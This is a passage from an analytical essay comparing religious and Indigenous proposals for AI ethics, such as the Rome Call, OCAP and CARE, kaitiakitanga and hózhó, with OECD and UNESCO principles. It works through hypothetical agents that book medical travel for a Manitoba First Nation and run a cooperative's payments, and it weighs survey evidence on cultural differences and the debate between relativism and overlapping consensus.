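But classical texts assigned many particular duties by caste, and a temple committee could tell the agent to put Dalits, the group the caste system ranks lowest, at the back of the queue. Varshney could reply that common duties rule this out, but classical authors often let the particular duty override the common one. In the *Bhagavad Gita*, Krishna tells the warrior Arjuna to fight his own relatives because fighting is a warrior's duty, even though non-violence is a common duty.

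For AI agents, the order has to be reversed, so that common duties set limits no community can remove. The distinction leaves open who decides which duties are common.

### Joint pledges and meetings with AI companies

Religious leaders have found it easier to agree on the Rome Call than on the theology behind it. Jewish and Muslim leaders signed it at the Vatican in January 2023. In July 2024, representatives of 11 religions met in Hiroshima, where 16 new signatories joined, including leaders from Asian religions. The organisers chose the city, which an atomic bomb destroyed in 1945, as a reminder of what a technology can do without moral limits. A Buddhist can endorse a statement about taking responsibility for machines without believing in a creator, which helps explain why the agreement is so broad and its six principles are so general.

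Companies have begun to consult religious thinkers directly. In late March 2026, around 15 religious thinkers met staff of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to help refine its "constitution", the written principles it uses in training. Two participants spoke to Scientific American. Greg Cootsona, who runs the organisation AI and Faith, was invited by email, and the ethicist Brian Patrick Green was invited through a friend of a friend. Green found the company sincere but recalled a question about "what do we do with this information now that we have it". People invited in this way can offer expertise, but no church had sent them as its representatives.

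Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* reports a total of more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, represented by scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists. On 30 April, Anthropic and OpenAI attended the first "Faith-AI Covenant" roundtable in New York, organised by the Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities. CP24 lists Hindu, Baha'i, Sikh, Greek Orthodox and Latter-day Saint bodies among those present. Scientific American describes a late April meeting with nearly the same mix of faiths, which may be the same event. The two lists, both incomplete, mention no Muslim organisation.

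The organisers want principles that companies will follow. Rabbi Diana Gerson, who took part, noted that religious communities have different priorities. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the non-profit Humane Intelligence, called such efforts a distraction at best. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute fears that these efforts leave out the question of whether to build the systems at all. Baker's criticism is fair for a meeting on how Claude should behave, but Leo insisted in October that people may refuse a use of AI.

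The Vatican has talked with Silicon Valley executives for almost a decade in the "Minerva Dialogues", according to USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the encyclical's launch, and Leo XIV (2026), in *Address of the Holy Father Leo XIV*, accepted his invitation to "walk together". The US bishops' Administrative Committee met technology firms and set up an AI task force, according to USCCB's *U.S. Bishops’ Administrative Committee Establishes a Task Force on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Because these talks are between institutions, the Church can at least follow them up. None of the reports identifies a change that a company made to a model because of what a religious leader told it.

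### Rules for people who do not share the faith

Many people would object that a religious premise can't justify a rule for everyone, because an atheist has no reason to obey a law that rests on the image of God, and a Hindu has no reason to accept al-Ghazali's five goods.

This is right about laws that have only a religious justification, but few of these proposals need one. The man in Leicester wants a named person to answer for the refusal whether or not he is religious. People can support that rule for different reasons, which philosophers call an overlapping consensus. Leo seems to accept the point himself. The National Catholic Reporter quotes him telling Catholic legislators in August 2026 that oversight should ensure "that no single ideology or interest dictates the values" in AI systems, a standard that would also apply to Catholic values.

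Legal personhood is a harder question. People of any faith or none can accept Leo's practical argument that owners could use the machine to avoid responsibility. But if researchers found good evidence that an AI system could suffer, many secular people would want the law to protect it, while a Catholic who believes that only God gives a rational soul could still deny that it was a person. A ban on personhood meant to hold regardless of the evidence would need that theological premise, and a legislature should not rely on it.

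Rules that a community applies to its own affairs need less justification. The mosque's donors gave zakat expecting it to go to certain groups, and many jurists exclude most non-Muslims from those groups. The agent can respect this restriction as long as the fund's other money is open to everyone. If the city council closed its own hardship scheme and sent people to the mosque, a non-Muslim family could reasonably ask why their heating now depended on a religious rule.

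## How the proposals compare with mainstream principles

No religious premise is needed to require that someone answer for what an AI agent does, and the OECD already has a similar rule. It is therefore unclear whether the communities' proposals add requirements to the mainstream principles or only restate them. If they only restate them, a company that follows the OECD and UNESCO texts has little more to do to meet the proposals of a First Nation or a mosque.

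### The case that the proposals restate familiar principles

The mainstream texts cover more than their critics often acknowledge. In the preamble to its Recommendation, UNESCO notes the UN declaration on Indigenous rights and a 1997 declaration on responsibilities towards future generations. It also wants the Recommendation to give societies "a basis to accept or reject AI technologies". The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) counts anyone an AI system affects, even indirectly, as a stakeholder. It lists social justice and the protection of natural environments among its aims. A 2024 revision added that people should be able to override, repair or retire a system that risks causing undue harm.

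On this view, communities mostly add detail to mainstream principles. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the 84 documents in the best-known survey of AI principles agree on five principles but not on how to carry out any of them. OCAP's rule that a First Nation should physically hold its data would be one way of protecting privacy.

This reading also gives communities a practical advantage. A First Nation that asks Canada to apply the OECD principles can point to a text the government has already accepted, and so avoid the argument about values that a new request would require it to win.

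### The case that they add something

To show that a proposal adds to the mainstream principles, its supporters need an example of a system that satisfies those principles and still wrongs the community. The clearest examples come from communities that refuse to let others use their data. *IKTRACE* (2026) describes the Algonquian Dictionaries Project, which covers a family of Indigenous languages in North America. The project forbids unauthorised data mining, and in one case it demanded that AI repositories delete improperly extracted data.

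A company that built a translation model from such data without the dictionary makers' consent would still do well on transparency, fairness and benefit if it named its sources and gave the model away.

*From Autonomy to Sovereignty* (2026), which applies Indigenous ideas of sovereignty to technology for disabled people, explains that the CARE principles put relational accountability and collective well-being above individual data rights. The OECD's list of values, by contrast, includes the "autonomy of individuals" but no equivalent for peoples. The OECD tried to stay neutral between cultures by avoiding the word "ethics", because ethical values vary with beliefs and traditions. It instead chose terms such as fairness and transparency, though people understand those differently too.

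### Six headings compared

According to *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025), major frameworks share eight principles, including human control of technology. The table compares six common headings. The middle column mainly follows the OECD. The right-hand column combines demands from several communities, and no single community makes all of them.

| Heading | What mainstream sets ask | What communities ask |
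|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Tell people when they are dealing with AI, explain results plainly and let them challenge a harmful one | Tell the people concerned what the system took from them, and keep restricted knowledge closed |
| Fairness | Do not discriminate, and reduce inequality | Reach those without records or a good connection, and take roles and family duties into account |
| Privacy | Protect each person's data | Let the group decide about information that describes the group |
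| Accountability | Make decisions traceable and manage risks, with each organisation answering for its own part | Name a person who answers to those harmed, and repair the harm in a way they accept |
| Human control | Make sure that a person can oversee, override or shut down the system | Give that power to the right people, such as guardians, a council or volunteers who know the case |
| Benefit | Produce gains for people and the planet, and share them widely | Give something back to the people whose data, land or knowledge made the gains possible |

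The proposals and mainstream principles are closest on transparency and furthest apart on human control. A technician in another country could satisfy the mainstream rule on oversight if he had a working off switch, but a Māori guardian would ask what he knew about the family whose records the agent was reading.

### Where one word covers two ideas

*Lost in Translation* (Oguine, Oguine and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews in which 14 experts from 10 countries defined five common AI values in their own cultural contexts. The experts described privacy as belonging to families and communities as well as individuals. They defined transparency as being able to trust and question a system, and fairness as access and representation more than equal outcomes. The paper calls such differences "translation gaps".

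The study explains these ideas better than it shows who holds them. It asked participants for a definition "based on your cultural context", which invites them to emphasise what is different about their culture. Both quotations about collective privacy come from one participant, listed as an academic in Bangladesh, but in one of them the speaker describes Māori families as an insider would. The label may be a mistake, since two other participants were from New Zealand.

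Group privacy can restrict outsiders while giving relatives more access. If a woman wants to sell her DNA data to a research company, her relatives could object because the data also reveals something about them. But the same idea might let an uncle read her medical file. Anyone who adds "group privacy" to a list of principles has to say which of these they mean, because many people who would welcome limits on outsiders would be horrified to have relatives read their medical files.

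Proposals about fairness divide in a similar way. One of the experts said, "you can't call it fair if people cannot even access it", and the OECD would probably agree, since it wants AI to include underrepresented groups. Fairness that depends on roles is harder to reconcile with mainstream principles. An agent that chairs a family's video call could give all eight people five minutes each, or let the grandmother speak first and for as long as she likes. A Confucian might think equal time disrespectful. But if the family's custom also kept daughters silent, it would contradict the OECD's principle rather than add to it, because an agent that followed the custom would discriminate.

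Community proposals and mainstream principles conflict less over transparency than Oguine and colleagues suggest. In one account, farmers asked how an AI tool knew whether it would rain, nobody could tell them, and they became uncomfortable about sharing their data. The OECD asks for plain information about the factors behind a prediction "where feasible and useful", so the tool's makers had failed the mainstream standard too. The main disagreement is about how open the data should be. An archive could satisfy most auditors by publishing every source an agent used, but a guardian of restricted stories might want even the stories' titles kept private.

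### What mainstream sets mostly lack

Some of the communities' demands have no real counterpart under the six headings:

- collective consent, which members' individual signatures cannot replace
- a right to refuse a system outright, even one that is safe, accurate and fair
- a share of the gains for those who supplied the knowledge, data or land, apart from any benefit to society as a whole
- duties to land, to ancestors and to descendants not yet born
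- rules bound to a place, which change from one territory or people to the next

UNESCO's Recommendation comes closest to the communities' proposals on several of these points. But the "societies" that may reject AI under it could be states, and a state can accept a system that one of its peoples rejects. Its reference to future generations also doesn't cover the dead, to whom Māori owe specific duties when an agent handles photographs of them.

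Collective consent is starting to appear in general work on data governance. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) proposes consent assemblies, in which a diverse group would work out terms for data use together. European Union data protection law requires consent to be free, specific and informed, and the proposal adds that people should be able to negotiate it and change it later. Such an assembly would be useful for a bank's customers, but it would not replace a First Nation's council, whose authority comes from the Nation and predates the service.

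Communities without a right of refusal may have to rely on protest. Mongabay's *In AI race, Indigenous values could guide environmental issues, researchers suggest* (2026) reports that protests stopped a proposed Google data centre in Chile. Sebastián Lehuedé, who studied the resistance, found that Indigenous peoples and local communities saw water both as something to own and as an active part of their daily lives.

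Mainstream principles may be moving towards the communities' position here. On 3 September 2026, the United Nations (2026) called on governments and companies to build into AI development and regulation Indigenous peoples' authority over systems that use their data, languages or knowledge. It also called for AI policies to treat Indigenous data sovereignty as a legal requirement. If governments did that, this part of the disagreement would largely disappear, but only because they had accepted something the earlier principles lacked.

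### Kaitiakitanga, hózhó and three mainstream principles

*Incorporating indigenous knowledge systems into AI governance* (Ray and Ray, 2026) compares fairness, accountability and transparency with two Indigenous concepts, *kaitiakitanga* (Māori guardianship) and *hózhó*, a principle of Navajo (Diné) philosophy that combines harmony, balance and beauty. *Hózhó* covers physical, mental, spiritual and social well-being, so a person with normal blood sugar who had fallen out with her family would still lack it.

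Ray's 2024 preprint, *Incorporating Indigenous Knowledge Systems into AI Governance*, connects kaitiakitanga with data sovereignty, ecological sustainability and fairness between generations, and hózhó with human well-being, sustainability and ethical uses of technology. He finds that both concepts stress interconnection, long-term thinking and community decision-making. He also sees tensions with mainstream ethics, because collective ownership can conflict with individual privacy, and the duty to restore balance after a harm is hard to apply when nobody can predict what an AI system will do.

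The mapping works best for accountability. Mainstream accountability mostly involves tracing a decision to whoever was responsible, while the Māori concept of *utu*, which Ray links to kaitiakitanga, also requires that person to put things right.

Hózhó corresponds only weakly to the principle of fairness. Ray suggests that its emphasis on balance could guide developers towards algorithms without bias, but balance within a person's life is different from equal treatment between people. A clinic's agent could treat patients fairly by giving them all the same 12-day wait, yet push one man's life further out of balance by scheduling his appointment during a healing ceremony.

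Of the mainstream principles, transparency fits these proposals worst. *Incorporating Indigenous Knowledge Systems into AI Governance* (2024), an earlier draft, claims that hózhó promotes transparency because people who value harmony will want socially responsible systems. It doesn't explain why they would want transparency, and someone could value harmony but prefer not to disclose everything. Guardianship can also count against disclosure, because a guardian sometimes has a duty to withhold knowledge.

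Taiuru rejects the comparison. He told Mongabay that treating the two concepts as equivalent units is "a methodological expression of colonialism" because it loses the specific content of each. He also objects to non-Indigenous engineers writing ethical frameworks about Indigenous data. Nicole Horseherder, a Navajo environmental activist, pointed out that Navajo people in high deserts and river valleys have their own local knowledge, so even "the Navajo view" may be too broad.

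Taiuru is largely right about the lost content. Ray's comparison uses both concepts to recommend advisory boards, consultation and sustainable design, all of which UNESCO's Recommendation already includes. Comparison itself can still be legitimate, since Indigenous networks compared many peoples' experience when they wrote the CARE principles.

The preprint also describes Māori tribes restoring the Whitefish River watershed, although the rivers of that name are in North America, and it calls the designer Angie Abdilla a Torres Strait Islander, although she is palawa-trawlwoolway. Such mistakes matter more than usual in a paper about respecting particular peoples. Ray and Ray claim to show that using Indigenous knowledge prevents projects from failing. But according to Mongabay, they regard their proposed mechanisms as theoretical until the communities themselves have tested or criticised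 them, which is a better description of the work.

### An agent that arranges medical travel

A First Nation of 900 people in northern Manitoba has a nursing station but no specialists. Canada's Non-Insured Health Benefits programme pays for members to fly to Winnipeg for treatment. Suppose the federal department buys an AI agent to book these trips and file the claims. A 67-year-old woman needs to see a heart specialist. The agent reads her referral, books the flight and hotel, asks for her daughter to travel with her and claims for their meals.

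The department has each patient sign a consent form. The agent identifies itself as AI, explains refusals in Cree or English, and sends appeals to a clerk who can overrule it. The agent approves claims at nearly the same rate for men and women. The wait for approval has fallen from three weeks to two days.

The department also tests the agent's security. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) warns that users may persuade an agent with broad access to retrieve data they are not meant to see. A violent former husband might try to find out in this way which hotel the woman is in. The First Nation would want protection against that as much as the department does, along with the plain explanations, the quick approvals and the right of appeal.

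However, nobody asked the First Nation before the agent started work. Under the chiefs' 2025 resolution, the department would have needed the First Nation's free, prior and informed consent, so the agent does not meet the community's list of principles, no matter how well it performs.

It also fails to protect group privacy. If 27 members fly to the same kidney clinic in a year, the company that runs the agent learns that at least 3 percent of the community has a kidney problem. Removing the patients' names would not prevent this, because the home airport identifies the Nation.

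A consent form doesn't cover everyone whose information an agent records, and this problem belongs on both lists. To justify the daughter's ticket, the agent records that her sister, who has never dealt with the agent, will look after her children, one of whom has epilepsy. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* asks whose consent should count when an agent affects people beyond the person who authorised it. Ordinary privacy principles already protect the sister and the child in theory, but the agent asked only the patient for consent.

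The woman would have preferred to travel with the niece she raised, who usually speaks for her at appointments, but the agent's form only allows a spouse or child as a companion. Applying the same rule to everyone is fair in one sense, but it ignores the niece's role in this family, which a clerk at the Nation's own travel desk would have known about.

That travel desk has closed. It cost $240,000 a year and the agent costs $90,000, so the department saves $150,000 a year. The First Nation has lost two jobs and received none of the savings, though the department can say that the public benefits.

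A supporter of the mainstream principles could reply that the First Nation is a stakeholder under the OECD's definition, because the agent affects it indirectly. An auditor who read the principles broadly might therefore require consultation and a share of the savings. But the OECD's text entitles stakeholders to information and a chance to challenge results, not to a decision in advance, so an auditor who read it more narrowly would approve the agent as it is.

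The department could instead pay the travel desk to run the agent on the Nation's own computers and let the council decide who sees any totals. That would use up much of the savings but meet most of the community's demands.

It could also create a privacy problem that the mainstream list covers. The clerk at the desk may be the patient's cousin, and a woman travelling for an abortion or HIV treatment may not want him to know. She would be better off dealing with a stranger in Winnipeg. A community that dropped individual privacy because it sounded Western would harm its own members. The Nation could keep control of the totals and still let any patient send her claim straight to the department.

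The proposals therefore do add requirements, mainly about who decides and who gains, but they don't make the older ones unnecessary.

### Whether any culture's ethics fits an agent

Both lists come mostly from people who were thinking about relations between humans. Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone (2026), in *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem*, argue that this causes problems when organisations apply the same vocabulary to AI agents. Words such as "trust", "memory" and "values" imply someone with a body and a continuous life who changes through experience. A deployed agent can look up notes from last month, but its model normally stays the same. They argue that an agent's behaviour is poor evidence of the inner states it would suggest in a person, but take no position on whether machines are conscious.

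They criticise Western psychology most, but they also apply their criticism to other traditions. Ubuntu, Buddhist and Confucian ideas of the self differ from Western ones, but they do not think "any cultural framework for human governance" was meant for agents.

This warning applies to the medical-travel case. Suppose the agent handles 7,200 claims in its first year with hardly a mistake, and the department then lets it decide which patients are too frail to travel alone. That record might have earned a clerk a promotion, but it shows only that the agent can book trips under familiar conditions, so the department should test it separately on the new task.

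The claim goes too far as a judgement on cultural ethics in general. Cree and Lakota writers draw on traditions with rules for dealing with stones, animals and other non-human beings, and Mead designed his Māori tests for things that were new to the tradition. Lasser-Chere and colleagues discuss none of these. Also, most of the communities' demands do not depend on what an agent is. The First Nation in Manitoba wants a say over its members' records whether the software has a character, a spirit or neither. The objection is stronger against proposals to give agents virtues, such as Liu's rules for robots, because a developer might mistake polite and consistent output for real loyalty.

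Lasser-Chere and colleagues find one use for Ubuntu. Because it treats accountability as communal, they suggest that community structures could share in overseeing agents, alongside individual people. They give the idea one sentence and don't describe how it would work. It also fits awkwardly with the rest of their argument. Elsewhere they want every output to be traceable to a named human, because responsibility easily disappears when an organisation attributes decisions to the agent, but it can disappear just as easily when a committee shares it.

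The two demands are compatible if the community supervises and a named person remains liable. Lasser-Chere and colleagues cite a precedent in company law. Nineteenth-century courts could not find a guilty mind in a corporation, so the law developed other ways to hold corporations responsible. One was strict liability, under which an organisation pays for harm whether or not anyone intended it. In Manitoba, a panel of patients, a nurse and a travel clerk could review the agent's decisions and suspend it, while a named official answered for mistakes and the department paid for them.

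The panel could not read every claim. If the agent handled 600 claims a month and got 5 percent wrong, a panel that checked 30 at random would have about a one in five chance of seeing no errors. It would do better to read every refusal and complaint, plus a random sample of the approvals. Its power to suspend the agent would also be of little use unless the department kept enough staff to book the flights by hand.

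## Who can speak for a culture, and which values bind everyone

For an agent to follow a community's values, someone has to state them, and some members will disagree with that statement. A review panel that can judge how well an agent books flights has no authority to say what a whole First Nation values.

In a hypothetical mountain community of 4,000 people, an AI agent answers requests and makes payments for the savings cooperative, and also runs the community's sound archive. An elected council of nine men and two women gives the agent two rules. It may play women's ceremonial songs only to women, and men's only to men. It must also ask a husband before paying his wife more than $200 from her own account, though it never asks a wife about her husband's withdrawals. The council says both rules are part of the community's culture.

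### Who speaks with what authority

A developer who wanted to check the council's statement could turn to several sources.

| Source | What it could tell the developer | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Elected council | Which rules the community has adopted and how members can change them | Nine of its eleven members are men |
| Elders | What the songs are for and who may hear them | They may know little about banking, or disagree with each other |
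| Scholars | How the rules fit with the rest of the tradition | Nobody in the community chose them |
| A company's consultants | Which problems an informed member would expect | The company picks them, pays them and can ignore them |
| Opinion poll | How many women and men support each rule | The wording can shape the answer |

Authority over one matter does not extend to others. An elder who knows who may hear a song, for example, has no special authority over a stranger's savings. When a decision has to apply to everyone, the council has the best claim to make it, because members can vote the council out and the council can repeal its own rules. Consultants have the weakest claim, because a company that dislikes one consultant's advice can hire another.

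A poll works best as a check on the council. If 70 percent of married women told pollsters they opposed the savings rule, the council would still have the formal power to make the rule, but it could no longer claim to speak for them.

Ubuntu and Confucianism have no council to speak for them, so a developer who wants an agent to follow one of these traditions has to rely on scholars, polls and the wishes of particular users.

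### The charge of essentialism

Essentialism means treating a culture as having one fixed set of values that all its members share. Younas (2025), in *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics*, argues that writers on AI ethics make a closely related mistake. They treat a culture either as a closed moral system or as a set of differences to accommodate within principles that others have already settled. The first view makes cooperation between cultures look impossible. Under the second, an engineer might add a "Confucian setting" to a product whose idea of fairness nobody in East Asia helped define.

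Younas thinks that values form when cultures meet, and he wants people from several traditions to write principles together from the start. His evidence is weaker than his criticism. He argues that a collection of more than 100 AI frameworks converges on ten themes, such as fairness and sustainability, but this is his own interpretation. Copying could explain much of the similarity. Mauritius, for example, used OECD members as its benchmark.

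He also generalises about traditions in the way he warns against. He cites the Mahdi and the Dajjal to argue that Islam does not present powerful newcomers as uncontrollable threats. In Islamic tradition, however, the Dajjal is a deceiver whose arrival is among the worst trials before the end of the world.

In *Culture in the Code*, Schmer-Galunder (2026) argues that values emerge from what people do together, so nobody can identify them simply by observing behaviour. Someone who immediately returns the value of a gift turns the exchange into a sale, because the delay is part of what makes it a gift. An agent that each evening returned every favour its user owed would look generous in the data but might offend her friends.

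In the cooperative, the agent's logs might show that husbands approve nearly every withdrawal. They would not show whether the wives accept the rule, have given up arguing, or keep their real savings elsewhere. They also would not show where the rule came from. If a city bank imposed it in the 1960s and the cooperative copied the form, the supposed tradition began within some councillors' lifetimes.

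Schmer-Galunder wants affected communities to have the authority to interpret their own values. She acknowledges that anthropologists developed many of their concepts while serving colonial administrations, and that they made the same mistakes she now sees in AI. The fieldwork she describes takes one to three years, which she admits is impractical. She also leaves open who within a community should do the interpreting, and the council and the wives disagree about that.

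Peoples with their own institutions have a good reply to the charge of essentialism. The chiefs who adopted a resolution on AI in December 2025 stated what they demanded without claiming to describe what every First Nations person feels, just as a parliament can pass a tax law without claiming that every citizen likes paying tax. The resolution is a dated text that a later assembly can amend, whereas members have no such way to change an outsider's list of "Indigenous values".

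The strength of this reply depends on the institution, though. If community members can't vote, stand for office or challenge a decision, a council can fix a culture in place more firmly than a foreign scholar could.

### What the older surveys found

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) is the largest survey of moral preferences about machines and one of the oldest. From June 2016, visitors to a website chose whom a driverless car should spare when its brakes failed. The study analysed 39.61 million of these decisions, from 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for sparing people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

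They also sorted 130 countries into three clusters. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in an "Eastern" cluster that includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. A "Southern" cluster, mostly Latin American countries, had an especially strong preference for sparing women. Participants had chosen to visit the site, so they were not a representative sample of their countries.

The design also limited what participants could express. In nearly all countries they preferred to spare women, but the website made them choose between women and men. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, put simpler versions of the dilemmas to people in the United States and Britain. In the group that had to choose, 87.7 percent saved the women. When another group could also choose to treat both equally, 97.9 percent did. A carmaker that relied on the first figure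 would have built in a preference that few people in the second group chose.

A later study, *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020), analyzed 70,000 responses to three classic dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. It found the same general pattern of preferences in every country, but the strength of those preferences varied widely.

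Conversations with chatbots are closer to what people ask of agents. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people born in 75 countries held with 21 language models in late 2023, and their ratings of the answers. All the participants spoke English, and they were disproportionately white, Western and educated. Even the most popular model, if shown beside three others, would have been an American participant's first choice only 45 percent of the time.

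Kirk and colleagues also simulated panels of 100 Americans who picked one model for everyone. All-white panels seemed to make better choices for the population as a whole than representative panels did, but their choices left non-white people worse off. A poll of the cooperative's members could hide a similar loss if it reported only a combined average for women and men.

Participants disagreed about how important it is for a model to reflect their values. Their ratings averaged 54 out of 100, with answers spread widely on both sides.

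The clearest evidence of cultural difference comes from Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*. They asked 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese people to imagine an ideal future AI, for example one that manages a home or helps a team. Several of their choices apply directly to AI agents.

| Share who preferred an AI that... | European American | African American | Chinese |
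|---|---|---|---|
| has autonomy | 28% | 48% | 76% |
| acts spontaneously | 25% | 31% | 63% |
| has feelings | 24% | 44% | 82% |
| deals with people on its own terms | 20% | 20% | 52% |

Chinese respondents also cared more about feeling connected to AI and less about controlling it. They still rated control 3.72 out of 5 on average, so most of them would probably want to be able to switch an AI off. The Chinese sample was younger, had higher relative incomes and was 70 percent male, but the differences remained after Ge and colleagues adjusted for these factors. The questions were also new, and nobody knows whether the answers predict how people treat a real agent that can spend their money.

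### Newer surveys and their samples

Global Dialogues is a repeated survey of what people around the world think about AI. Each of its seven waves covered about 1,000 people in 50 to 70 countries, according to *The Global Representativeness Index* (2026). The samples match the world well on gender and fairly well by continent, but they score only 0.34 out of 1 when the index combines country, gender and age. The survey can give a rough idea of world opinion, but it includes only 15 to 20 people from an average country, too few to represent any one people's views.

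*The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* has larger national groups but few older people. Only 17 of its 228 German participants and 23 of its 205 Chinese participants were 50 or over. A developer building an agent for elderly parents in China would learn more from this sample about people their children's age than about the parents.

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant chose among four answers to each of 20 everyday requests. Three answers differed in values, for instance between tradition and secular reasoning. Most people's choices averaged out near the middle, but every country had many people who leaned clearly towards tradition and many who leaned clearly away.

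A good national sample can still miss a small cultural community. First Nations people make up about 3 percent of Canada's population, so a random sample of 1,500 Canadians would include only about 45 of them, spread across many Nations.

### How much a group tells you about a person

Differences within groups are usually larger than differences between them. In the study by Ge and colleagues, a person's group accounted for 5 percent of the variation in how much people wanted control over AI, 17 percent in how much they wanted connection with it, and 33 percent in whether they thought it should have qualities such as autonomy and feelings.

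By a rough calculation, 5 percent means that if European American and Chinese respondents were paired at random, the European American would care more about control in roughly 65 percent of pairs, counting ties as half. Assuming this of every pair would be wrong about a third of the time.

In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) used provisional data from the latest World Values Survey, which asked people in 24 countries whether AI is good or bad for humanity. They sorted the 40,960 respondents into eleven profiles by their other values and social position. The profiles accounted for only 0.7 percent of the variation between favourable and unfavourable answers, so a person's general outlook predicted their view of AI poorly. This figure does not measure differences between cultures, because the profiles cut across countries.

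Religion was a particularly bad predictor of whether people called AI good. Among those who gave an opinion, 49 percent in one religious profile and 61 percent in another did so, putting the two profiles near opposite ends of the range. Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco, which Flanders and Nungsari group together as religious and traditional, were the most favourable group of countries, at 66 percent. The best predictor was whether someone thought that science and technology make the world better.

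Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, seem to find the opposite. They trained a simple statistical model to predict each person's country from the survey answers of 500 people in India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. The model was right 89 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent expected by chance.

Both results can be true. If Indians and Brazilians differ slightly on each of a hundred questions, a person's hundred answers together will usually reveal which country she is from. But her country is little help in predicting her answer to any one question. Developers usually face this harder task, because an agent has a user's location and must guess what she wants. It may be reasonable to choose a greeting based on her country, but not to decide whether a payment needs her husband's approval.

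The wording of a survey can widen this gap. Agarwal and colleagues asked people in India, Brazil and Japan which AI answer was more typical of their country's values. A woman in the mountain community could correctly say that the savings rule is typical and still hate it.

### Relativism and human rights

Moral relativists hold that right and wrong depend on a culture's beliefs, and universalists deny this. *The Relativistic Car*, an article on self-driving vehicles, shows how the two views can lead to different verdicts. Suppose most people in the mountain community accept the savings rule and most people in the capital reject it. A relativist has to conclude that the rule is right in the mountains and wrong in the capital, while a universalist has to conclude that it is either right in both places or wrong in both.

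Relativism appeals to people who remember what outsiders have done in the name of civilisation. But under relativism, a wife who objects to the savings rule is wrong by definition until she persuades a majority. Relativism doesn't protect the community either, because if most people in the capital believe they should impose their own rules on the mountains, then doing so is right for them. First Nations organisations mostly avoid this problem by appealing to self-determination as a right of all Indigenous peoples.

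Pak-Hang Wong warned in a 2020 commentary, *Cultural Differences as Excuses?*, that governments and companies can use culture to escape ethical demands. They may say that local people don't care about privacy, or that they value state intervention more. Wong argues that such claims cannot override human rights. Wong adds that people who take a human rights approach to AI have neglected culture, although they need it to justify rights within different traditions and to make those rights work in practice.

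The savings rule fails this test because the UN convention on discrimination against women gives both spouses the same rights to manage their property. The song rule probably passes, because women and men each keep some songs to themselves and nobody loses money or standing. That would change if the men's songs recorded who owned which field and the council used those songs to settle disputes.

An Indigenous council that relies on the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples could hardly reject this limit as foreign, because Article 44 guarantees the Declaration's rights equally to women and men.

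One Canadian case shows how hard it can be to tell a community's rule from an outsider's. Under the Indian Act, a First Nations woman lost her Indian status if she married a man without it, but a First Nations man kept his status whomever he married. In the 1970s, the National Indian Brotherhood, which later became the Assembly of First Nations, opposed a legal challenge to this rule, partly because it feared losing the Act's protections.

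Sandra Lovelace, a Maliseet woman, took her case to the UN Human Rights Committee, which found in 1981 that Canada had violated her right to enjoy her culture with other members of her community. Parliament changed the law in 1985. The law had kept Lovelace from both her culture and her rights, so the committee did not have to choose between them.

### Pluralism and overlapping consensus

The philosopher Charles Ess defends an ethical pluralism in which cultures share a norm but interpret and apply it differently. He often uses privacy as an example. Many Western thinkers value it for the individual's sake, while many East Asian thinkers value it for what it does for the family or society, but both can support data protection laws.

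If the shared norm is equal respect for women and men, the song rule is a plausible interpretation of it. A savings rule meant to protect families from debt, as the council might claim this one is, would also cover husbands, since they run up debts too. As a quick test, swapping the sexes would leave the song rule unchanged but turn the savings rule into one that the nine men on the council would presumably refuse.

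Paulo and his co-authors, writing about self-driving cars, argue that people can understand equal treatment in different ways, and they prefer the concept of impartiality. An agent that ignored sex would have to play the women's songs to men. An impartial agent could instead apply the same principle to everyone: each group decides who hears its ceremonies.

In what John Rawls calls an overlapping consensus, people support the same principles for different reasons. Because each person's reasons come from their own beliefs, they keep to the principles even when they gain the power to do otherwise, unlike parties to a truce.

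Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, applied this idea to AI in 2020. Since there is no moral theory that everyone accepts, he suggested that developers look for principles that people with many outlooks can endorse. Human rights were one candidate, because they have support in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought.

The consensus is weakest on cases like the savings rule. Nearly every state has joined the convention on discrimination against women, but many did so with reservations about family law. If the consensus has to include everyone, it can't forbid the savings rule.

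Rawls counted only reasonable outlooks, meaning those whose holders accept other citizens as free and equal. The savings rule fails only because of this condition, so the council could fairly complain that somebody had settled the matter before the discussion began. People who want to forbid the rule should admit this and argue for women's equality directly.

### Agreement on a rule without shared reasons

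People can also agree on a practice without sharing any principle behind it. The philosopher Jacques Maritain reported that participants in UNESCO's 1940s discussions of human rights agreed on a list of rights as long as nobody asked them why. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues argued similarly in 2020 that cultures can sometimes settle practical questions about AI while disagreeing about more abstract values.

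The cooperative might manage this with a rule that the agent tells both spouses about any large withdrawal from a joint account, but not about withdrawals from personal accounts. The council could accept the rule because it worries about debt, many wives because they want control of their own money, and the bank regulator because it wants to prevent fraud.

Such an agreement is less stable with an agent than with a clerk, because the agent handles new cases without asking anyone. For example, a woman might withdraw her half of a joint account to leave a violent husband. If the notice exists to prevent debt, the agent has little reason to send it. If it exists so that spouses can watch each other's spending, the agent should send it, and the husband will learn that she is leaving. People who never agreed on the reason for the notice can't tell the developer whether the agent should send it.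 They would have to settle the dangerous cases in advance, and have the agent withhold the notice and call a member of staff when in doubt.

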